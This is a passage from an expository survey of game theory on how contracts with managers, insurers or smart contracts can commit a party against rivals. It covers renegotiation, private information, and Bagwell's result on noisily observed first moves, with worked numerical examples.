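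The partners can't solve this by adding a clause that forbids changes, because courts generally don't enforce such clauses. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, quotes Justice Cardozo's 1919 opinion in a New York case: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Some economists have proposed letting parties register contracts that nobody can modify. Schmitz shows that this could do harm even when well-informed parties want it. In his model, an employer deals with the same worker on two successive projects. To save on bonuses for the first project, the employer may threaten to give the worker no incentive to work hard on the second if the first fails. If the parties can renegotiate, the threat is sometimes not credible, and the worker then works hard on both projects. The model has no outsider whom the contract is meant to influence,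 so it doesn't settle whether the law should help firms bind themselves against rivals.

Promising to pay an outsider a large fine if the contract is renegotiated doesn't help much either. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the partners can bribe the outsider to waive the fine, and will do so whenever the original contract requires something wasteful. Like Schelling with his specialist firms, they suggest that a market might develop for third parties known to be incorruptible.

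Renegotiation is less damaging if the other side sees the final terms before it acts. In Merzoni's (2008) *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners and managers of a duopoly can revise their contracts once. Everyone then sees the final terms, and the managers choose output. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can even use them to collude. They do this by agreeing to pay each manager an amount that covers his effort only if both firms restrict output. If one owner then writes a more aggressive contract, the rival's manager stands to lose and demands new terms. Both firms renegotiate and end up in the ordinary delegation equilibrium. In the earlier duopoly, the aggressive owner would get 11.52 instead of the 18 that each owner earns when both firms make 3 units. Merzoni suggests that chief executives' contracts at big companies may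 be visible enough, since shareholders usually have to ratify them.

### When one partner knows more than the other

To change a contract, the partners have to agree on a price for the change, and they may fail if one of them has private information. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an incumbent firm that uses a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The contract promises high severance pay, which makes layoffs expensive, so the firm would keep its workforce and its output even after a competitor entered. A potential entrant who reads the contract expects a crowded market and may stay away.

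Once the entrant has entered for good, however, the firm and its workers would both gain from lower severance pay and lower output. Dewatripont found that if they are equally well informed, they renegotiate, so the contract doesn't deter entry. The contract can deter entry if, by the time they renegotiate, the firm has learned something about its own business that the union doesn't know.

For example, suppose layoffs after entry would save the firm either 4 or 12, with equal odds, and only the firm knows which. Layoffs would cost the workers 2, and the contract sets severance pay at 10. A firm that would save 12 pays the 10 and lays workers off, while a firm that would save only 4 keeps them. Keeping them is wasteful, because with severance pay of 3, both the firm and its workers would gain from layoffs.

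But the union can't offer lower severance pay only to firms that would save 4. If it asks for 4, firms of both kinds accept, and the workers gain 4 − 2 = 2. If it insists on 10, they gain 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so it does better to insist. The firm can't solve the problem by making the offer itself, since a firm that would save 12 would gain by making the same offer and claiming it would save only 4.

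The entrant would therefore face a full-sized incumbent half the time. If it would earn 5 against a smaller incumbent and lose 7 against a full-sized one, it would lose 1 on average by entering, so it stays out. If the union knew the firm's savings, the incumbent would always shrink and the entrant would enter. Private information usually makes a contract worse for its parties, but here it helps them by keeping them from undoing their own deterrent.

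The union has to be quite uncertain for this to work. If the possible savings were 4 and 5, the union would do better to settle for 4, and the incumbent would always shrink. The effect also weakens over time, because a firm that doesn't pay the 10 reveals that it would save only 4, so the union could lower its demand in a later round. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore write that private information may slow the parties' return to an efficient arrangement. That delay may be enough against an entrant who can't survive a bad first year.

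### Promises that are expensive to replace

Dewatripont's firm and union renegotiate after the entrant has moved. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study rivals who act at the same time, as in the duopoly. The danger there is that an owner will drop the published terms before production begins. Each principal publishes a contract with a delegate who has private information, and each pair can then secretly rewrite its contract.

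Accounts differ on when the partners can rewrite the contract. In Caillaud and colleagues' own summary, they can do so both before and after the delegate learns his private information. Gerratana and Koçkesen, describing the same article, give a simpler sequence in which the partners rewrite only before the delegate learns it, and the delegate may then quit. Rewriting at both stages is a harder test for the contract because the partners have two chances to undo it.

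A published contract can survive in a variant of the earlier duopoly where firm 1's manager bears a personal cost of 0 or 3, with equal odds, for every unit he makes. Owner 1 never learns this cost. The manager learns it before production, can quit at that point, and has no money to pay the owner in advance. Firm 2 is unchanged.

Owner 1 must reimburse a high-cost manager 3 per unit. A low-cost manager could claim to have high costs and pocket the reimbursement. To prevent this, the owner must pay a low-cost manager a premium of 3 for every unit the owner would ask a high-cost manager to make. Under a secret contract, the owner asks a high-cost manager to make very little in order to save on premiums.

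| | Secret contract | Published contract |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for a low-cost manager | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Output of a low-cost manager | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Output of a high-cost manager | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Output of firm 2 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Owner 1's average profit after pay | 6.25 | 6.48 |

The published contract promises a low-cost manager a premium of 3.6 instead of 1.5. Firm 2 reads it, expects more output from firm 1 and cuts its own from 5 to 4.8 units. With firm 2 at 4.8, owner 1 would do best to switch to a contract that asks a high-cost manager for only 0.6 units and pays a low-cost manager a premium of 1.8. But the manager has to agree to the change, and he won't give up the larger premium without compensation. If the owner compensates him in full, the change saves no money and the firm loses profitable sales, so the published contract stands. The bonus in the original duopoly had no such protection,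 because the owner and manager together gained 2.25 by dropping it.

The owner can use this kind of promise to commit to producing more than he would under a secret contract, but never less. If he published a contract with a smaller premium and less output, he would later want to offer the manager better terms, and the manager would accept.

In quantity competition, owners want to commit to producing more because outputs are strategic substitutes, so the more one firm makes, the less the other wants to make. Prices are usually strategic complements, so a firm that expects its rival to charge less will charge less itself. If a manager is committed to selling more and sets a lower price, the rival cuts its price too, and the owner is worse off. The owner would want a commitment to a high price and fewer sales, but a generous promise to the manager can't provide one. Firms that compete in prices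 therefore lose the public contracts that helped both owners in Fershtman and Judd's model. In the more general condition that Caillaud and colleagues give, commitment depends on whether the delegates' actions are complements and on how each principal's welfare changes with the opponent's action.

The commitment is also expensive for owner 1, who gains only 0.23 in the example because most of the benefit from firm 2's restraint goes to the manager as a larger premium.

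### Gains that the partners cannot share

Renegotiation can fail even when everyone is fully informed, if one partner would lose from the change and the other cannot compensate him. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) analysed this case in *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints*. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, both partners in the model see the opponent's move, can make the contract depend on it, and can renegotiate after it. Because the partners can't transfer utility to each other, the contract keeps its commitment effect in a certain class of games.

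Suppose a group has given a negotiator sole authority over a dispute, and the other side has just defied his threat. Backing down would be worth 3 to the group but leave the negotiator worse off by 2. If the group could pay him 2.5, he would back down and both would be better off. Without that payment, he keeps fighting. An elected official who would lose his seat by backing down is in roughly this position, since his supporters can't legally compensate him in cash.

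Owners and managers can pay each other money, so this obstacle rarely protects the contracts in the duopoly models. It can appear in a weaker form when one party is poor. Schmitz notes that a worker without wealth can receive payments but can't make them, which makes utility partly non-transferable. The obstacle is probably more important for governments, unions and public officials, unless someone finds a way to pay discreetly.

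### A partner who cannot see the opponent's move

In Gerratana and Koçkesen's work, the obstacle to rewriting a contract is that the partner whose consent is needed may not know what the opponent has done. This obstacle doesn't require secret costs or a ban on payments. A bank can see how much capacity its borrower has added but perhaps not what the borrower's competitors have built, and a seller may learn that an agent has sold an item without learning the price. The partners can then base payments only on what their own side does.

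In the bargaining game, suppose the responder plays in person but first takes out an insurance policy that pays her $1.50 if the talks fail. The insurer learns whether there was a deal but not what the proposer offered. The responder now refuses a low offer of $1, because $1.50 is better, and accepts a high offer of $5. A proposer who believes she has this policy makes the high offer, so the insurer pays nothing.

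If the proposer offers low anyway, the insurer stands to lose $1.50. Both the insurer and the responder would be better off if it instead paid her 75 cents to accept the offer. She would get $1.75 in all, and the insurer would lose half as much. An insurer that could see the low offer would agree, and the commitment would collapse. But a responder with a high offer would also want the extra 75 cents, and the insurer would otherwise pay her nothing. Since the insurer expects high offers, it turns the request down. No revised policy can attract only the responders with low offers, because the insurer would have to pay more than 50 cents for a deal to beat the $1.50, and a responder with a high offer would want that money too.

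In the previous section, a weak contract was never worse for the responder than a tough one and was sometimes better. That objection doesn't apply here, because the responder is never worse off with the tough policy. The insurer might refuse the policy, however, since somebody else's mistake could cost it money. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that the responder can then pay the partner for a deal instead. If she promises $1.50 for any deal and nothing otherwise, she still refuses low offers and keeps $3.50 of a high one.

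Commitment fails in their battle of the sexes, the left-or-right game from the previous section. The second player gets 2 if both players go right and 1 if both go left, and neither gets anything if they mismatch, so she wants to commit to going right. To do this, she promises an outside partner a penalty of more than 1 if she goes left.

Suppose the first player goes left anyway. The second player offers the partner 50 cents to cancel the penalty, to be paid whichever way the second player then goes. The partner doesn't know which way the first player went, but accepts because under the old contract the second player would have gone right in either case and the partner would have received nothing extra. The second player then goes left and keeps the other 50 cents of her payoff, so the contract's threat against the first player fails.

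The insurer was suspicious because a request to change the policy could cost it money if the offer was high. In the battle of the sexes, the second player commits to doing the same thing whatever happens, so the partner always gets the same payment and has no reason to be suspicious of a better one.

When one partner to a contract can't see the opponent's move, the contract can't make pay depend on that move. This also limits the threats the contract can support, even when nobody can rewrite it. In the previous section, the follower in the duopoly hired a manager who would make 4 units if the leader made 4 and would otherwise flood the market. Suppose the leader makes 6. Flooding the market then means making 6 units and earning nothing, while making 4 would earn 8. The contract must therefore pay the manager at least 8 more for making 6 units than for making 4. The same reward applies if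 the leader makes 4, but moving from 4 units to 6 then lowers the follower's profit only from 16 to 12. A manager who works for the profit plus this reward would flood the market in that case too. Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that, in games with this kind of regularity, when the leader's move changes, the follower's reply can only change in the direction its own interest would take it. In the duopoly, this means the follower's output can't rise when the leader's output rises.

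Renegotiation narrows the possibilities further. *Strategic effects of renegotiation-proof contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2012) shows that only subgame-perfect outcomes survive in some games, while in a large class of others the contracts still have strategic effects. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) extends the analysis to games in which the players have private information from the start. The second mover gets the best payoff that any renegotiation-proof contract allows if the other side can read the initial contract; otherwise, that outcome is only one of several possible equilibria. Publishing a contract that the partners could rewrite is therefore still useful, provided that they would not want to rewrite it.

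The partner must remain unable to verify the opponent's move, because otherwise the two partners could make payments depend on it and the commitment would fail. A responder who can forward the proposer's letter to her insurer has no commitment, because she can prove that the offer was low and ask for new terms. For the commitment to work, the proposer must know about the policy without the insurer knowing about the offer. Dewatripont and Maskin made a related point about two-party insurance contracts, in which the parties may deliberately go without monitoring or accounting systems so that neither learns enough to renegotiate.

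### A coin toss that deters renegotiation

The obstacles described so far depend on circumstances that the partners may not face, but *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) shows how a contract can create private information on purpose. The setting is Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1990 model, in which an employer wants a worker to make an effort that the employer can't see.

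Suppose the worker's utility from a wage is its square root, and effort lowers her utility by 2. Effort raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. A contract that pays 49 for success and 9 for failure gives her an average utility of 6 if she makes the effort, or 4 after subtracting the 2 for effort. She also gets 4 if she doesn't make the effort, so she is just willing to make it. If she does, the employer pays 39 on average.

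Once she has made the effort, and before anyone knows the result, the risk in her pay no longer serves a purpose. A flat wage of 36 is worth as much to her as the contract and saves the employer 3. But if she expects a flat wage, she has no reason to make the effort. Fudenberg and Tirole found that with ordinary contracts the worker can't be relied on to work. In their equilibrium she sometimes shirks, which leaves the employer unsure what to offer her.

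Attar and colleagues add a coin toss to the original contract. If the employer proposes new terms, the worker can report this privately, and the toss then either improves or worsens her original terms. Only she sees the result, and she then decides whether to accept the employer's proposal.

| Terms | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 49 | 9 | 39 |
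| After a lucky toss | 81 | 25 | 67 |
| After an unlucky toss | 25 | 1 | 19 |

The worst terms are worth 4 to the worker before subtracting the disutility of effort, the same as a flat wage of 16. The employer's cheapest useful proposal is therefore a flat wage just above 16. An unlucky worker accepts it, but a lucky one refuses, and the employer then pays 67. He would pay about 41.5 on average, compared with 39 if he proposes nothing. He would have to offer 64 for a lucky worker to accept too. He therefore leaves the contract alone, the worker makes the effort, and nobody tosses the coin.

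The report and the toss have to stay private while the employer can still make proposals. Otherwise he could tailor his proposal to them, for example by offering good terms only to a worker who hasn't reported anything. But if the original contract is carried out, a court has to be able to check which wages apply. In the 2025 version, the messages pass between the worker and the mechanism, which would normally require a trusted mediator. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), the Toulouse School of Economics paper that replaces the 2025 version, describes the solution as a contract that discloses its messages only when it is carried out.

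Both versions propose using a smart contract for this, a program on a blockchain that executes an agreement automatically. Everything on a public blockchain is visible, so the program can't show a toss result to the worker alone. The 2026 paper therefore makes the toss public and hides the worker's choice. She can keep the original terms, bet on heads, or bet on tails. She records her choice in scrambled form, using a function that nobody can reverse, and later publishes the choice itself, which anyone can check against the record. The employer sees how the coin fell but doesn't know whether she won. Attar and colleagues include working code.

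Writing a contract as a program doesn't by itself prevent renegotiation. Attar and colleagues point out that many smart contracts include functions that let authorised people pause them or replace their code, much as an operator can change an AI agent's instructions. Some developers require several signatures for a change, or impose a waiting period so that users can leave before it takes effect. The coin toss, by contrast, works even though the parties remain free to change their contract.

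### What a rival would need to know

Attar and colleagues' models contain only a principal (the employer) and its agent (the worker), and the employer wants to stop himself from spoiling the worker's incentives. A firm that wants to influence a competitor must instead convince the competitor that the firm and its manager won't undo the contract together. The coin toss doesn't solve this problem as it stands.

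The partners can leave the visible contract unchanged and undermine it with a private one. Suppose owner 1 puts the bonus of 3 per unit into a program that nobody can alter, and firm 2 reads the code. Owner 1 and the manager can still agree privately that the manager will hand the bonus back. He then makes 4.5 units, and the pair gain the same 2.25 as before. Similarly, Attar and colleagues' basic mechanism fails if the employer can offer a side payment that depends on what the original contract pays out. They repair it by fixing the wage paid after a failure, so that the wage doesn't reveal the worker's message. A competitor would need assurance about every private agreement that could change the manager's incentives, including those not recorded on a blockchain.

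The coin toss also relies on the delegate's dislike of risk, which makes the lottery so expensive for the principal. Suppose instead that both care only about the average amount of money they receive, that rewriting the contract after a rival's move would bring them 1, and that the toss raises or lowers the delegate's pay by 10. The principal proposes slightly more than the unlucky amount. Half of the time the delegate accepts, so the principal gets the 1 and pays 10 less than average. The other half of the time the delegate refuses, and the principal pays 10 more. The tens cancel out, leaving the principal ahead by about 0.5 on average, so he makes the proposal. The rival then faces a committed delegate only half of the time. A lottery with more outcomes and higher stakes would make successful proposals rarer, but the delegate would have to be able to bear the losses.

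The delegate must also be unable to prove early what it reported. If it could show the principal its hidden message, the principal could make an offer that depended on the message, and the threat of the coin toss would disappear. Two partners who both want to escape a commitment to a rival have more reason to find a way to show each other the evidence than a worker and an employer, whose interests are opposed at that point.

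Commitment to a third party would be simpler if the program made the move itself, as in Fershtman and Kalai's instructive delegation, because there would be no manager whose pay the owner could secretly change. In Schelling's house sale example, a program could hold the buyer's money and release no more than $16,000 to the seller. The seller would have to be able to read the code, see that nobody could replace it, and know that the buyer couldn't find another $1,000 elsewhere.

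## A slightly noisy view of the first move, 1992 to 2000

Even if the published terms stay in force, the other side still has to read them correctly, and it may have only a leaked copy, a press report or an old filing. The rival sees none of the contract in Katz's model and all of it in the models of the 1980s. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell (1992) studied the case in between, where the follower gets a noisy signal of the leader's choice, meaning one that is sometimes wrong. He concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. The paper appeared in a journal in 1995, and economists spent the rest of the decade arguing about whether the conclusion holds once players may randomise.

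### Bagwell's theorem

Bagwell takes a game in which two players choose at the same time and lets one of them go first. The leader picks an action, and the follower responds after seeing only a random signal that depends on that action.

The theorem requires every signal to be possible after every action, a property that Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) call full support in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. It also requires the follower to have a single best reply to each action the leader might take. Under these conditions, the pure-strategy equilibria of the noisy game lead to the same play as those of the simultaneous game. This is true however small the error rate, so in pure strategies a signal that is wrong once in a million times helps the leader no more than pure noise.

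To see why, suppose that the leader plays some action for certain in equilibrium. The follower's expectations are then correct, so it is sure of this action before any signal arrives. If the signal points to a different action, either the leader deviated or the signal is wrong. Since signals are sometimes wrong and the leader never deviates in this equilibrium, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong and makes the reply it had planned. But if the follower's reply is the same after every signal, the leader can deviate without changing that reply. The leader will therefore keep to its action only if that action is already its best response to the follower's fixed reply. Both players are then best-responding to each other as if they had moved at the same time, so the outcome is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

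The converse is easier to show. If both players follow a pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game and the follower ignores its signals, neither player gains by deviating. The leader has no better action because it can't influence the follower, and the follower has no use for the signals because it is already sure of the leader's action.

In the duopoly from the earlier sections, suppose firm 2 expects firm 1 to make 6 units and learns firm 1's output from a report with occasional misprints. Firm 2 makes 3 units. If the report shows 4.5, firm 2 assumes a misprint and still makes 3. Firm 1 can therefore make 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18, so an output of 6 can't be part of a pure equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is the Cournot outcome, in which each firm makes 4 units.

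Delegation contracts have the same problem. If firm 2 is sure that the other manager's bonus is 3 per unit, a report of a zero bonus won't change its output, and owner 1 saves 2.25 by dropping the bonus. Katz's result rests on the same calculation, but here firm 2 sees the contract almost perfectly and has no reason to act on what it sees. The problem also arises when firms compete in prices. Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* considers a leader whose price the follower sees with a normally distributed error. The follower charges the same price whatever it observes, so the leader gains by undercutting the price it was expected to set.

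### A two-by-two example

Bagwell illustrated the theorem with a game in which each player chooses between S (Stackelberg) and C (Cournot). The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, since C gives it 6 rather than 5 if the follower plays S, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower plays C. The follower's best reply to C is C, so each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, it copies that action. The leader would then get 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S, and the commitment value is 1.

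When the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, there is a second pure Nash equilibrium, in which the leader plays C because the follower plans to play C whatever the leader does. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because the follower's plan is an empty threat. After seeing S, the follower would get 2 by playing S and only 1 by playing C.

A tiny error rate in the signal removes the pure equilibrium that subgame perfection had selected and supports the one it had rejected. A follower who expects C takes a signal of S for an error, and its best reply is still C, so the threat is no longer empty. The equilibrium in which the leader plays S fails because a follower who expects S plays S whatever signal it receives, which lets the leader get 6 by playing C.

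The example also shows how much the result depends on the two conditions. Suppose that the follower sees the leader's true action with probability q and otherwise sees nothing. It never gets a false signal, so if it sees C, it knows that the leader played C. Suppose also that it plays S unless it sees C. The leader then gets 5 from playing S. From playing C it gets 4 with probability q and 6 otherwise, or 6 − 2q on average, so S is at least as good whenever q is 1/2 or more. A follower who sees nothing half of the time can therefore hold the leader to S in pure strategies, although one whose signal is right 99% of the time but otherwise false can't. The leaks in Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game were harmless because the proposer either saw the true contract or knew that it had seen nothing.

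The follower no longer has a single best reply to S if its payoff from answering S with C rises from 1 to 2. A follower who is sure that the leader played S then loses nothing by answering a signal for C with C. If the error rate is e, the leader gets 5 − 2e from S and 4 + 2e from C, so there is a pure equilibrium in which it plays S as long as e is no more than 1/4. Exact ties like this are rare unless someone designs them, for instance by paying a manager the same for either reply.

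### Three equilibria at the same error rate

With the original payoffs, let e be the probability that the signal is wrong, whichever action the leader takes. The signal is either s or c. In the pure equilibrium, both players choose C and each gets 4. The other two equilibria are in mixed strategies, and Bagwell derived them himself.

If the follower thinks the leader played S with probability m, it expects a payoff of 2m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − m from playing S and m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m from playing C. These are equal at m = 1/2, so the follower copies whichever action it thinks is more likely and is willing to randomise only when it thinks the two are equally likely.

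The leader gains 2 whenever the follower plays S instead of C, whatever the leader itself has done, and gives up 1 by playing S itself. Let x be the probability that the follower answers s with S, and y the probability that it answers c with S. If the leader plays S, the follower plays S with probability (1 − e)x + ey. If the leader plays C, the probability is ex + (1 − e)y. The difference is (1 − 2e)(x − y), so the leader is indifferent when

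2(1 − 2e)(x − y) = 1, or x − y = 1/(2 − 4e).

A leader who randomises must be indifferent between the two actions. When the error rate is below 1/4, this indifference requires x and y to differ by less than 1. The follower must then randomise after one of the signals, so that signal must leave the leader's two actions equally likely.

Suppose that signal is c. If the leader plays S with probability p, a false c arrives with probability pe and a true one with probability (1 − p)(1 − e). The two are equal when p = 1 − e. A follower who sees s is then confident that the leader played S, so x = 1, and the leader's indifference gives

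y = 1 − 1/(2 − 4e) = (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e).

This is the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. When the leader plays S, it gets 5 unless the signal is wrong and the follower answers the false c with C, which costs the leader 2. That happens with probability e(1 − y) = e/(2 − 4e), so the leader earns

5 − e/(1 − 2e).

In the other case, the follower randomises after s. The same steps give p = e, y = 0 and x = 1/(2 − 4e), and the leader earns 4 + e/(1 − 2e). *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), a laboratory test of Bagwell's claim, calls this the noisy Cournot equilibrium because it approaches the Cournot outcome as the noise vanishes.

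| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower answers s with S | Follower answers c with S | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Cournot, any noise | never | never | never | 4 | 4 |
| Noisy Cournot, 1% noise | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Noisy Stackelberg, 1% noise | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| Noisy Cournot, 10% noise | 10% | 62.5% | never | 4.125 | 3.70 |
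| Noisy Stackelberg, 10% noise | 90% | always | 37.5% | 4.875 | 2.10 |

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader keeps 99% of its commitment value at an error rate of 1% and 87.5% at an error rate of 10%. The probability y can't be negative, so the equilibrium exists only for error rates up to 1/4. Above 1/4, even a follower who believed every signal would make too many mistakes for S to be worthwhile for the leader.

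Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this game across the whole range of error rates. At an error rate of exactly 25%, the follower acts as if every signal were correct, and the leader may play S with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 and earns 4.5. With slightly more noise, only the pure equilibrium remains, and the leader's payoff drops straight to 4. Turocy also found that the high-commitment equilibrium returns when the signal is wrong at least three quarters of the time, because the follower can then infer the opposite move from it.

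The duopoly behaves in much the same way if firm 1 must choose between 6 and 4 units and firm 2 between 3 and 4. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, firm 1 earns 18 − 6e/(2 − 5e), where e is the error rate. That is 17.97 at a 1% error rate and 17.6 at 10%, compared with 16 without commitment. This equilibrium exists only up to an error rate of 20%.

### Randomising to keep a signal credible

The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader nearly everything it wants, but the players behave oddly in it. At an error rate of 1%, the follower sees the signal c in about 2% of games. Half of those signals are errors, and the other half are correct because the leader played C.

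The equilibrium depends on this balance. If the leader always played S, the follower would dismiss every c as an error, and the leader would want to switch to C. If the leader played C more than 1% of the time, the follower would answer every c with C, and the leader would then strictly prefer S. So the leader has to break its commitment just often enough for the follower to take c seriously.

Yet the leader has no motive to get the frequency right, since S and C both bring it 4.99. A follower who sees c has no motive to keep to its 49% either, since it is indifferent between its two replies. Each player's odds serve only to keep the other player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs.

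All mixed equilibria have this feature, and in many games people accept it without much trouble. A player in matching pennies, or a tax office choosing whom to audit, randomises to stay unpredictable. The leader in Bagwell's game, however, would like the follower to know exactly what it has done. It randomises only because the follower would have no reason to pay attention to what it observes if the leader were perfectly predictable.

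The equilibrium is easier to picture with large groups of leaders and followers who meet at random. Of every hundred leaders, 99 always play S and one always plays C. About 49% of followers play S whatever the signal, and the other 51% act as if the signal were correct. No individual randomizes, but something still has to bring the groups to these proportions and keep them there.

The signal is worthless to the follower. At 1% noise, the follower earns 2.01 on average, exactly what it would earn by playing S whatever the signal shows. This matters much more once the follower has to pay to see the signal.

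### The case for the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed equilibria. According to Huck and Müller, the paper called the restriction to pure strategies "not compelling" and said that nobody had justified it. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that, under certain regularity conditions, every game of Bagwell's type has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the noise goes to zero.

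Players might not play the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, because the pure Cournot equilibrium also exists. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore constructed a theory of equilibrium selection, which aims to predict a single equilibrium for a game. They combined elements of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory with elements of Harsanyi's 1995 theory. Their theory selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. They also gave several arguments for why perfectly rational players should regard this equilibrium as the only focal point.

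Continuity is an argument for their choice. Nearly every theorist expects the leader to play S when the follower has a perfect view. It would be strange if one misprint in a million made the same two players switch to C, and the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is the only one of the three that avoids that jump. Comparing payoffs doesn't settle the choice, because the leader prefers this equilibrium (4.99 against 4) and the follower prefers the pure one (4 against 2.01).

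Adolph and Wolfstetter called the selection principle "unusual" because it discards a strict equilibrium in favour of a weak one. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating alone. Under noise, the pure Cournot equilibrium is strict, but the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is weak because an indifferent leader loses nothing by deviating. Many theorists consider strictness a strong reason to select an equilibrium, because a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium after small changes in payoffs and beliefs.

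In Bagwell's example, however, the follower has little incentive to ignore the signals, as recommended. When the leader plays C, a follower who copies the signals makes a mistake only when the signal is wrong, and then gets 3 instead of 4. The average loss is 0.01 at an error rate of 1%, and a millionth at an error rate of one in a million.

### Commitments against a series of entrants

Adolph and Wolfstetter extend Bagwell's result to reputation. An incumbent firm faces a new potential entrant in each of a series of markets. In each market, the incumbent earns more than 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if the incumbent accommodates entry and −1 if it fights. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b (a number between 0 and 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and b − 1 if it enters and the incumbent fights.

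David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of meeting an incumbent disposed to fight can keep entrants out of all but the last few markets. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts suggested that year that such a disposition might come from an earlier commitment. A contract that rewards managers for fighting entry would be one such commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether an incumbent with the power to commit would choose to fight if entrants saw its plan with a small error. In their model, the incumbent has this power only with a small probability, below b.

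They found a single equilibrium outcome, in which every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights. Entrants know the equilibrium plan, so they disregard any report that contradicts it. An incumbent without the power to commit announces the same plan, so the report doesn't help entrants tell the two kinds of incumbent apart either. If the plan includes fights, an uncommitted incumbent would still accommodate in the last market where the plan calls for one, because it has no later entrant to frighten. The entrant in that market therefore expects a fight only with the small probability that the commitment is real, and it enters. A committed incumbent would then do better with a plan that accommodates in that market. Entrants wouldn't react to the change, because they ignore the reports, so no plan that includes a fight can be part of an equilibrium.

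Like Bagwell, Adolph and Wolfstetter don't let the incumbent commit to a random plan. Their result needs this restriction, and they accept that random plans might bring back several equilibria, including one in which commitment keeps its value.

### Several leaders and several followers

Delegation models often have two owners who set contracts and two managers who respond, so a result for one leader and one follower does not fully cover them. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, published as an article in 1998, allowed any number of leaders and followers. They confirmed that a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium may not survive even the smallest noise. But they also proved that, for generic payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game does survive, meaning that equilibria of the slightly noisy game come arbitrarily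 close to it. Bhaskar (2005), in *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment*, calls such an outcome accessible.

"Generic" means that the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, such as a follower who is indifferent between two replies. Güth and colleagues stress that the result depends crucially on this condition. The result also covers only finite games, which excludes those where a firm can choose any output on a continuous scale. If a game has several subgame-perfect outcomes, the theorem guarantees that one of them is accessible, but it may not be the one a particular leader prefers.

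According to Huck and Müller, Güth and colleagues also showed that any equilibrium outcome of the simultaneous game in which the leaders use pure strategies remains an equilibrium outcome under noise. So with more players, there is still a choice between an equilibrium that preserves commitment and one that doesn't.

### Where learning leads

The arguments on both sides so far assume that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked instead where large groups of leaders and followers would end up if they gradually adopted whichever strategies were working. They simplified the payoffs in Bagwell's game without changing anyone's incentives.

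In the Cournot equilibrium without noise, every leader plays C, so followers who would copy the leader's action earn the same as followers who would always play C. The share of copiers can therefore drift upwards, and once it passes one half, leaders do better by playing S. With noise, copiers sometimes respond to a false signal by playing S. They then earn slightly less than followers who ignore signals, so their share shrinks again.

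Oechssler and Schlag found that under a broad class of smooth learning processes, groups that start near the Cournot equilibrium return to it. The region from which they return doesn't vanish as the noise becomes small, even though the penalty for copying does.

The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium does worse under the replicator dynamic, the standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to how far they beat the average. When nearly all leaders play S, followers do slightly better by playing S whatever signal they see. As more followers do this, leaders begin to gain by playing C. The signals are then worth following again, so followers go back to copying them and leaders go back to S. The two groups circle the equilibrium without settling there, though they do settle under a modified version of the dynamic that biologists use.

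Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite groups whose members imitate successful strategies or switch to better ones, and occasionally change at random. If random changes are rare and each group has more than 1/e members, where e is the rate of random changes, play in the long run is almost always at the Cournot equilibrium. At a rate of 1%, this means more than 100 leaders and more than 100 followers. In groups of that size, at least two random changes are needed to dislodge the Cournot equilibrium, whereas a single one can be enough to start a move away from any other resting point. The analysis does not establish what happens in smaller groups.

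Only the continuous best-response dynamic favours the leader. In this process, a small fraction of players at each moment switch to the best reply to the other group's current behaviour. As the noise vanishes, almost every starting point then leads to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. But players have to know the exact proportions in the other group, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. Players who see only a limited sample of past games can't tell whether 1% or 2% of leaders play C, and the equilibrium depends on such differences. In their later article, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (2000), they concluded that almost all the processes allow the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage, and that many lead only to that equilibrium.

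This is the best support Bagwell's prediction received in the 1990s. It applies to large groups of anonymous players who learn by trial and error, and less so to two firms whose lawyers study a single contract.

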